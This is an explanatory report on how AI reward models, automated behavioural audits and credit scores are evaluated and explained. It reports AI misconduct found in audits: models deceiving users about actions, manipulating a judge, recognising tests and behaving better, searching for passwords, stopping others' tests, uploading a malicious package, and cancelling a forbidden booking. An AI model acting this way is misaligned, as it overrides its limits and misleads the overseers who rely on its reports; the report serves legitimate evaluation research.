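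The method improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are correct and correctly weighted, so it does not cover cases where the model adds a bad one.

Changing the criteria also makes scores harder to trace. Two answers that scored 0.8, one early in training and one later, may have been graded with different rubrics. A developer who wants to compare them has to save the rubric version used for each score, perhaps with a hash as in RULERS.

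### What the list leaves open

A saved rubric lets an outsider recompute a score, find the verdict that decided it and dispute that verdict. The outsider could show, for example, that answer A won because three minor merits together outweighed a theft, but couldn't show from the rubric that 5 was the wrong weight for the theft. None of these methods derives its weights from a moral argument. ProRubric adds up the weights it was given, and QA-LIGN's average treats honesty and helpfulness as equally important without a stated reason.

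Who writes the criteria matters for the same reason. Physicians wrote the criteria that exposed the bad medical answers, and most people accept that physicians know what good medical advice is. Language models drafted QA-LIGN's questions and the criteria that Rezaei and colleagues added during training. For a moral rubric, it is much less clear whose criteria should serve as the check.

Judges may reach wrong verdicts even with good criteria and weights, and agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), four judge models applied rubrics to 792 attempts at biology problems with known answers. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another, but only 0.24 with whether the attempt reached the right answer. The second correlation is low partly because only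 47 attempts succeeded. Still, failed attempts earned 46% of the rubric points on average.

Training can make unsound verdicts more common. In the medical study, two judges marked the model's answers on the physicians' criteria before and after training on the weighted sum. The judge related to the training judge gave a pass where DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a fail on 27.5% of the criteria before training, and on between 44% and 46% after. A record based on the more lenient judge would list all of these criteria as met.

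## Finding out what an opaque reward model rewards

A rubric's score comes with a list of verdicts, but a reward model trained on comparisons returns only a number. If it scores the answer "stop and help" at 2.0, a developer may want to know what the model rewards in general, where it learned to reward that, or why this particular answer got 2.0. Researchers have different methods for each question.

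### Scoring every possible one-word answer

The most direct way to find out what a reward model rewards is to try every answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a piece of text that a language model reads as one unit, such as a word, part of a word or a scrap of code. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in models based on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 in those based on Meta's Llama 3.

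Two models from the same developer gave these results:

| | Gemma-based model | Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope", "joy" | "freedom", "love", "life", "imagination", "opportunity" |
| Among the lowest | "rape", "Hitler", "murderers", racial slurs | Fragments of code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

The low score for "homosexuals" is disturbing, and other words for groups of people also scored low. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in answers that annotators rejected as harmful, but they couldn't check this because developers document their training data poorly. When they searched for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared for both the question about the greatest thing ever and the one about the worst, so the model seems to penalise the word whatever the question.

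Christian and colleagues also compared the models with more than 12,000 visitors to a website, who had chosen between pairs of things from Wikipedia. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Between a reward model and the visitors it was only 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th of more than 7,000 items, while the models' average rank was 6,591st. The visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, so some of the disagreement does not reflect errors in the models.

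Asking for the worst thing ever instead of the best did not simply reverse the ranking, since code fragments scored badly on both questions and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both. Scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones when the question asked for the best thing, and on average they varied more among negative words when it asked for the worst. Christian and colleagues think that asking annotators only for the better answer may make reward models less sensitive to differences between bad answers, though they did not test this.

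Each of these scores comes from an experiment in which only the word changes, so any difference in score must come from the word. It is less clear how far the results extend, because real answers are rarely one word long, and a Llama-based model has more than 16 billion possible two-token answers to score. A model that gives "homosexuals" a very low score as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is might still give a high score to a fair-minded paragraph about gay people.

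### How "love" and "freedom" came from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of these differences. They used psychologists' lists of words about agency (pursuing one's own goals, as in "success") and communion (relationships with others, as in "family"). Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference is only relative, since the ten highest-ranked tokens of the Llama-based models still included more communion words than agency words, 3.7 to 2.3 on average. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

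The same difference exists in the language models that developers start from. In theory, training a model on a reward r, with the usual penalty for drifting, multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. One can therefore work backwards from any two models to the reward that would turn one into the other. Christian and colleagues did this for Gemma and Llama with the score

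½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability Gemma gives a token and q is the probability Llama gives it. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the score is 0.48. The first factor keeps out junk: a token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a much larger difference in logarithms, but its score is almost 0. Of all tokens, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50, and "Love" came second to last, at −0.39, just above a formatting mark.

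This is only a resemblance between base models and reward models. To test whether the base model causes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained one reward model from Llama and one from Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for the first third of training and then stayed open. With another dataset, closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a gap remained between models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, and those based on Llama or Gemma.

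Since only the base model differed, it must have caused the gap. The two base models differ in size, design and training text, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters. But it shows that a developer can't learn everything a reward model rewards by studying the annotators' choices.

### Recovering written principles

The choices are still worth studying, since they are what the developer pays for. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse constitutional AI in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, starting from people's choices and looking for principles that would reproduce them:

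1. A language model reads a pair of answers and the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model decides which answer each principle favours in each pair, or that the principle is irrelevant.
4. The program drops principles that don't help to predict the choices or that rarely apply, and returns the best of the rest.

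A language model then tries to predict unseen choices using only this constitution. That test is too easy if the model would make the same choices as the annotators without it, so Findeis and colleagues also reversed every choice in one dataset. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. On a larger sample, the figures were 34% and 61%. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same principles, so the result also depends on how well the model can follow principles that contradict its usual choices.

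The method describes what annotators' choices favour, which can include principles that nobody would have written down. For example, "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of the relevant choices in two large datasets. A reward model could learn even this slight preference.

A principle can predict annotators' choices without having influenced them. If the longer answers also give more reasons, "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the answer with more reasons" will predict the same choices, though perhaps only one of them influenced the annotators. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may fit equally well and that they can't tell which principles people used. Editing the constitution changes the verdicts of the model that reads it, but doesn't show what influenced the annotators. Testing that would require showing the annotators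 edited answers.

This test is easy to run on a reward model, which can score any number of edited answers, but the edits can mislead too. *RATE* (2024) uses a language model to change one feature of an answer and compares the scores. One test measured the effect of starting an answer with a vowel, and the researchers had added typos to the answers that did. One such answer scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which no longer began with a vowel, scored −5.6. The vowel seemed to lower the score by 2 points, but the language model had also corrected the typos. When it then edited the rewrite to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, which both lack the typos, gives the correct effect of zero.

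### Features that predict people's choices

Asking a language model for principles limits the search to those it thinks of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) let a statistical method find the features first:

1. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites its input as a combination of a few features, then describes the difference. It has 32 features to choose from and uses about four per pair.
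2. A language model describes each feature in words after reading five pairs in which it is strong. A second model checks the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop any description that fails.
3. A regression estimates how each feature changes the chance that people choose an answer, after adjusting for length. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' regression on style worked in a similar way.

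AUC, a common measure of how good such predictions are, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Averaged over seven datasets, the features reached 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same choices reached 0.766. A short list of readable features therefore captures most of what can be predicted about the choices, but misses a good deal.

On LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, more than any other feature. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that the refusals were usually right and the winning answers often unsafe. They then swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and the model's other abilities did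 not suffer.

This intervention shows that the labels on those pairs made the reward model unsafe, but not why people chose as they did. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features influenced anyone's choices, but that a reward model can learn a feature either way.

Movva and colleagues' clearest example is a dataset in which annotators were 34 points less likely to choose answers that emphasised sustainability. In the pairs they examined, sustainability had nothing to do with the question. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices might mark down answers that emphasise sustainability even when somebody asks about it.

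### Tracing a score to training comparisons

Influence functions address the question of origin for individual comparisons. They estimate how a result would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied them to reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They first choose a small validation set of comparisons that they trust, and then compute for each training comparison

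influence = −(gradient of the validation loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the comparison's loss)

A gradient measures how a loss changes with the model's parameters, and H measures how sharply the training loss curves. A reward model might have a single parameter, the weight it gives to length. An annotator chose a long, empty answer, so the loss on that comparison falls as the weight rises, with a gradient of −2. The preferred answers in the validation set are concise, so the validation loss rises with the weight, with a gradient of 3. If H is 4, the influence is −3 × (−2) / 4 = 1.5. This is positive, so the comparison makes the model worse on the validation set. To trace a single answer's score, one would replace the gradient of the validation loss with the gradient of that score.

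Min and colleagues took 15,000 real comparisons and switched some of the labels to favour longer answers. Influence scores picked out these labels with an AUC of 0.80, and labels switched to favour flattery with an AUC of 0.71. On the original data, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Reversing a small number of suspicious labels and retraining made the model more accurate on the validation sets.

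The results depend on which validation set is chosen. The concise set flags annotators who prefer long answers, while a set of good long answers would tend to flag choices of short ones. When Min and colleagues took their validation comparisons from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. Choosing a validation set for a moral score means deciding in advance which verdicts are right.

A training step can also score as highly influential simply because its gradient is large. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a small language model during reinforcement learning, so that its true source was known, and tested whether influence methods could find that source. Ranking the training steps by gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance. In two of three runs, it matched or beat the best method that took the behaviour into account. Nautiyal studied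 policies rather than reward models, but the same check would be easy to run on a reward model.

### Looking inside the model

To find out why one particular answer got its score, a developer can also split the score into contributions from the model's own parts. In *reward-lens*, a software library for this purpose, Nadaf (2026) uses the fact that a reward model's last step is a weighted sum:

r = w · h + b

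Here h is the list of numbers that reaches the final layer, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. Since h is the sum of what each part of the network added, the score can be split exactly into contributions from those parts, just as the bank's estimate of default risk can.

Nadaf tested these contributions by replacing a part's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and running the model again. For one pair of answers, the three largest contributions came from parts in the last three layers, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9. Replacing these parts' activity barely changed the score, while replacing the activity of a part in the first layer changed it by 30.3. Over three pairs, the average rank correlation between contribution and the effect of replacement was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another. Three pairs per model is a very small sample, but the contributions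 clearly can't be taken as causes.

Nadaf's explanation is that other paths through the network compensate when a late part changes, but nothing can compensate for damage at the start. This can't be the whole explanation for the last part, because only a rescaling step comes after it. That part may contribute about the same amount to both answers, in which case swapping its activity would change little.

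Even a correct division among layers would do little to explain why "keep your appointment" scored 0.5. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) therefore builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score comes from a small number of features that people can interpret. These features still need testing, because changing a feature that is strongly associated with a behaviour may have little effect on that behaviour, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out.

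Developers can also change the weights w directly. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits them to make a reward model rely less on superficial attributes of an answer. Across five reward models, the edits raised scores on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Nadaf considers it an open question whether such repairs last, because a reward model that no longer rewards long answers in a test may still reward them once a policy starts training against it.

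## Automated audits that grade a model's conduct

Besides knowing what a reward model rewards, developers need to know how the finished model behaves. One way to find out is an automated audit, in which one AI model tries to provoke bad conduct in another and a judge model grades the result. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for running these audits, in October 2025. The company has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI company would control the tool.

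### From a scenario to a published average

Each audit starts from a *seed*, a short description of a scenario to explore. The *auditor* model fills in the details, plays the user to the *target* (the model under test) and makes up the results of any tools. The *judge* then scores the finished transcript. The auditor can react to what the target does, and can rewind the conversation to try something else if the target refuses, whereas MACHIAVELLI's labelled scenes are fixed in advance. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, which has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily).

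One of the scenarios that Anthropic explored with Petri was whistleblowing. A transcript might develop as follows:

1. The auditor invents a company and tells the target that it is an office agent with full authority to act on its own.
2. It gives the target an email tool and asks for a summary of some documents for tomorrow's meeting.
3. The target opens the files, which the auditor writes as it goes, and finds a memo about dumping toxic waste in a river.
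4. The target emails a regulator, and the auditor replies that the email has been sent.
5. The judge gives the transcript a high score for whistleblowing and cites the message with the email.

In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from different companies scored every transcript, so each published average combines 1,086 scores. If the judges gave one transcript 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, it would add 0.9 / 362, or about 0.0025, to the target's average.

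Someone with the transcripts can also trace an average score back to the behavior behind it. For example, Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users. The researchers read the transcripts behind that score and found that the model often did things nobody had asked for, then misdescribed them when questioned.

The averages mean little by themselves because they depend on which seeds are used. Adding twenty seeds about corporate crime would probably raise every target's whistleblowing average, even though no target had changed. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

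The whistleblowing score also depends on a moral judgment made by Anthropic, not by the judge model. Anthropic counts whistleblowing as a fault in current models because they often see only part of a situation and misunderstand it. There is some evidence for this, since models sometimes tried to report companies for dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in candy. But someone who thinks an agent should report a poisoned river would count an email reporting one in the target's favour. The judge's citation makes the email easy to find but doesn't help settle whether sending it was wrong.

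### The audit of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic publishes the results of its own, larger audit in system cards, the reports on safety and abilities that accompany new models. For the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. Two auditor models each worked through the list, running about 2,300 sessions in total, and a single session could include dozens of conversations. The judges scored several dozen dimensions, including cooperation with fraud, self-preservation, ignoring explicit constraints, warmth and being fun to talk to.

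Some sessions gave the model real tools on isolated computers, with copies of Anthropic's code. Real tools matter because an auditor that invents every tool result can easily produce inconsistent or implausible ones.

Anthropic normally uses an older model as auditor and judge so that a new model doesn't grade itself. But Mythos Preview was so much better at provoking bad conduct that Anthropic ran the audit once with Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles and once with Mythos Preview. The particular findings differed, but the overall comparisons between models did not, and Anthropic saw no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. These results are weaker evidence against shared blind spots than against favouritism, because Anthropic trained both models.

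Mythos Preview improved on earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of safety. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary, puts the model's average score for misaligned behaviour at about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, as read off a chart. Misaligned behaviour here includes both helping people do harm and taking harmful actions on the model's own initiative. Outsiders can't trace the score back to particular sessions because Anthropic keeps much of the internal audit private. It does so because future models might otherwise learn to recognise the scenarios from their training data, which would make the test less valid.

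### How the scores affect releases

Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview as an agent inside the company, a team had 24 hours to test it. They ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including a large audit and attempts to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic's research leadership reviewed the recommendation before allowing this use.

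The scores also support broader claims about risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the alignment assessment as one of four reasons to believe that severe, pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed. The other three concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and the way the current models were trained. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeats the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

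An audit score is one piece of evidence among several, so a worse score doesn't automatically stop a release. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on the audit, then released Claude Mythos 5.1, which it called a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. Audit scores are also useful in marketing. In its launch announcement for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour low and included a chart of the audit results.

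Anthropic runs the audit regularly during training, so it can use the results to decide what to change. It reports that its assessments don't share prompts, tools or detailed scenarios with training, which should prevent a model from learning the test. But if developers keep adjusting the training until the scores look good, they are still selecting models by their scores.

### Grading models by their makers' rules

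Petri's built-in dimensions reflect what its designers consider good conduct. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 16 models from six developers against rules published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 for each rule. A judge model then decided whether each answer followed the rule.

In the main comparison, a company's own model both answered the prompts and judged the answers. The idea was to set a minimum standard, since a model should at least satisfy its maker's rules in the opinion of its maker's own judge. The results were:

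| Company | Rules | Answers that followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 64% |

Averaging over judges from all three companies gave similar figures. But the figures don't rank the companies' conduct, because each company had to meet different rules, and a company could raise its score by publishing easier rules. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on a research chatbot named Sparrow. The percentages also don't show how often the models fail in everyday use, because Ahmed and colleagues selected prompts to produce a mix of good and bad answers. The models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well out of date.

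OpenAI has a rule about preventing imminent harm that tells the model to admit its lack of expertise in a dangerous situation and give only generic advice. Several models instead explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them all as breaking the rule. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording, which the judges followed at the expense of its purpose. They discovered the problem by reading the judges' explanations. Someone who saw only the low scores would have concluded that the models did not try to prevent harm.

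Anthropic has since begun grading its models against its constitution. For Mythos Preview it used 15 dimensions, from specific traits such as honesty to whether the model's overall behaviour reflects the constitution's intent. A judge asked about overall intent could excuse the CPR instructions, but a verdict about the intent of a long document is harder to dispute than one about a single sentence.

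### Whether the judges are right

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) grades 26 chatbots against a code meant to keep people from becoming unhealthily attached to them. Under the code, a chatbot should not flatter users, invent a personal life, or offer itself as a replacement for human relationships. The test uses 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT, and makes 3,147 checks on the replies. Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate of violations, breaking the code in 13.8% of checks, while Claude Opus 5.5 broke it in 28.6%.

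The judge was Claude Opus 4.6. Huang and colleagues report that a comparison with human judgments confirmed its reliability. Using GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge hardly changed the ranking of the chatbots (rank correlations were at least 0.96).

A stable ranking is good evidence that the comparison doesn't depend on one judge's peculiarities, but all three judges could still miss the same faults. Claude Opus 4.6 also helped choose the checks. A requirement became a check for a given message only if Opus 4.6 had flagged at least one of three older chatbots for breaking it. Any violation it can't recognise is therefore likely to be missing from the test as well as the scores.

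Agents are harder to judge than chatbots because what they do may differ from what they write. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, November 2026) examines 2,160 simulated episodes in which an agent dealt with an airline's or a shop's customers. The benchmark scores each episode by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one, while a judge model reads the conversation. When the judge graded the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdict matched the benchmark's in only 56.2% of episodes. Since both return only a pass or a fail, 56.2% may not be much better than chance.

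In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a flight reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. Two people independently labelled 120 of the episodes, and they confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it should not have. The evaluators treated these 11 as follows:

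| Evaluator | Forbidden changes it passed |
|---|---|
| Judge model | 10 to 11 |
| Judge model with the policy document | 10 to 11 |
| Strongest judge model | 6 |
| Strongest judge model with the policy document | 0 |
| Simple rule, no model | 0 |

The strongest judge caught all 11 when it had the policy document, but it also gave failing grades to most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly. The simple rule only compares whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. It could hardly miss a forbidden change because it takes the first fact from the benchmark's answer key, which a company whose agent serves real customers doesn't have.

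Im's judges decided whether an agent had done its job, so their error rates may not apply to audits of harmful conduct. But a judge in such an audit could make the same mistake, swayed by a considerate conversation and overlooking what the agent did. Where an act leaves a trace, such as a deleted file, a program can check for it, just as Liu and Wang's judge used a program to count letters. This works in audits that use real computers, but not in fully simulated ones, where the file exists only in the auditor's messages.

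A model may also try to influence its judge. In one case, a judge rejected work by an early version of Mythos Preview several times, partly because of a technical error. The model then inserted text meant to manipulate the judge, and in its private reasoning it correctly identified this as an attack. Anthropic found fewer than ten such cases and thinks the attempt would have fooled few judges.

### Models that recognise a test

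A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make its audit score too favourable. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests for this reason. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that in scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real situation of that kind.

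Counting such remarks isn't enough, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs that it privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge rated the internal evidence on a scale from 1 to 10. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. (The 29% comes from an earlier method, so it doesn't belong in this series.)

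A score of 6 or more means that the sense of being tested affected a concrete choice by the model. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this sense changed the model's behaviour. The audit is still informative if the model merely added a remark about the test, but it is misleading if the model declined to commit a fraud that it would have committed in real life. Researchers can investigate this by suppressing the internal activity associated with tests and seeing whether the model behaves worse. The 24-hour check of Mythos Preview included an audit of this kind.

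Another remedy is to make the test more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds, for example adding concrete names and places. It also added a classifier that reads each of the auditor's messages before the target does and requests a new version if the message seems implausible. The median relative reduction in how often Claude models said they were being tested was 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both. Anthropic expected unstated awareness to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

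The new, more realistic seeds introduced opportunities for misconduct later and surrounded them with mundane material, so some targets missed those opportunities. A model may therefore score lower for acting without permission only because it did not notice the chance. The third version of Petri has an add-on, Dish, which tests a model with the instructions and software it would have in real use.

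A model can also mistake a real environment for a test and do damage as a result. After several incidents during cybersecurity testing, Anthropic found that Claude models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers install software.

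Anthropic found that such acts came both from a model mistaking reality for an exercise and from recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to complete a task. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both problems.

A model may also recognise that it is acting badly. When Anthropic examined cases of unwanted behaviour by Mythos Preview, it regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment during the acts, even where the model's written reasoning did not clearly show them. A model could therefore do well on a questionnaire about right and wrong and still behave badly.

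### Rare acts in large averages

Even if a model behaves naturally throughout an audit, averaging its scores can hide severe acts. Suppose a judge scores 2,300 sessions from 1 (harmless) to 10 (very harmful). One model scores 1 in 99% of sessions and 10 in the other 23, for an average of 1.09. Another scores 2 in a fifth of its sessions and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.20. The second model has the worse average, though most people would much rather use it.

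Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues found in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) that a person reading transcripts caught misconduct the automated scores had missed.

An audit may also miss misconduct because it never occurs during the test. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview's internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%. If an audit were a random sample of 2,300 sessions from ordinary use, an act that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would appear in only about one audit in five, and an act that occurs once in 500,000 would appear in about one in 200. Auditors improve these odds by deliberately creating temptations, but they can do so only for misconduct that somebody has thought of.

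Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's 24-hour check, but staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In some, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords it was not supposed to have. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one test, and it stopped similar tests that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. According to Anthropic, the check missed such conduct because the incidents tended to occur in very long sessions, which are hard for an auditor to simulate, because the worst acts were rare, and because the short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

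Anthropic responded by having an auditor continue real sessions that had gone wrong, to see whether a new model would make the same mistake. This makes rare situations common in the test, but it favours new models whose faults appear in different situations. Anthropic acknowledges this bias but doesn't think it had much effect on the results for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also built a separate test of reckless conduct, in which the model has to finish a difficult task under time pressure, with nobody to ask, and the easy option is to destroy something. The final version of Mythos Preview took destructive action in 0.3% of cases. For the main audit, it plotted each session's score for recklessness against its score for deception instead of giving only the averages. Sessions in which a model did damage and hid it appear in one corner of the plot, and the final version had none there.

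None of these scores measures how much damage an act would do outside the test. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was less inclined to act recklessly than Opus 4.6, but that its reckless acts tended to have worse consequences because it was more capable and people used it for more things.

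## Scores of people, and the legal duty to explain them

Companies score people as well as machines. A credit score estimates how likely someone is to pay, and lenders treat it as a judgment of that person's reliability. Someone with a bad score can go to court over it, and European judges have had to decide what kind of explanation that person can demand.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

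An Austrian woman known in the court papers as CK wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by a credit agency, now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

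The agency had sent CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. In 2019 a federal court ruled that nobody could understand from this how the score had come about. The agency still gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty. CK challenged that decision before a Vienna court, which noticed that the score she had received indicated *very good* credit. If so, the phone company had acted on a different assessment, and the agency had poorly explained a score the company had not used.

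The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency had to explain to her. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), but it first had to settle whether a credit agency makes decisions at all.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Anyone subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

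A credit agency can have a legal duty to explain a score even when the lender decides whether to give credit. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved, a lender had refused someone credit because of a SCHUFA score, and he wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the duty to explain the score would fall only on the lender, which usually doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the GDPR's duties on automated decisions now fall on the agency as well as the lender.

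Whether a score counts as a decision depends on how people use it. The same score could be a decision when a phone company refuses everyone below 60, but only information when a bank clerk reads it alongside a full application and often disregards it. The ruling doesn't specify exactly how much reliance makes a score a decision.

### What the explanation must contain

In CK's case, the CJEU held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency must explain the procedure and principles that it *actually* applied to her data to reach the result. However complex the calculation, the explanation must be concise and in plain language, and she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. If the agency gave the phone company a different assessment from the one it sent CK, it must show her the one the company received and explain the difference.

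The court also ruled that an agency can't comply by just handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. CK needs the explanation so that she can give her side and contest the decision, and most people couldn't do that from a page of algebra. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

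An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted much more, including CK's data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. He also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The expert asked for a record, whereas the CJEU required an explanation. A second expert could use the record to recompute CK's score and check whether the agency was telling the truth. A plain summary is more useful to CK herself, but she can't tell from reading it whether it is true. This is a serious weakness here, because the agency seems to have already sent her the wrong score. But the court said only that a formula is not *enough*, not that agencies may always keep it from everyone.

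### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general rule, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. An agency that wants to withhold information because it is a trade secret or contains other people's data must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. This partly solves the problem of checking, since a judge can compare the plain summary with the formula even if CK never sees the formula. It works only if the judge, or an expert assisting the judge, understands what the agency has handed over.

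A defendant in the United States got much less explanation in *State v. Loomis* (2016), although prison was at stake rather than a phone contract. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

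The maker of COMPAS kept its weights secret, so Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether his scores were accurate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and not as the deciding factor in a sentence. It also required sentencing reports to warn judges that:

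- the maker does not disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies had raised the question of whether such scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population.

These warnings are sensible, but a judge can't work out from them how far, if at all, to discount a score of "high risk" in a particular case. The justices had not seen the weights either, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

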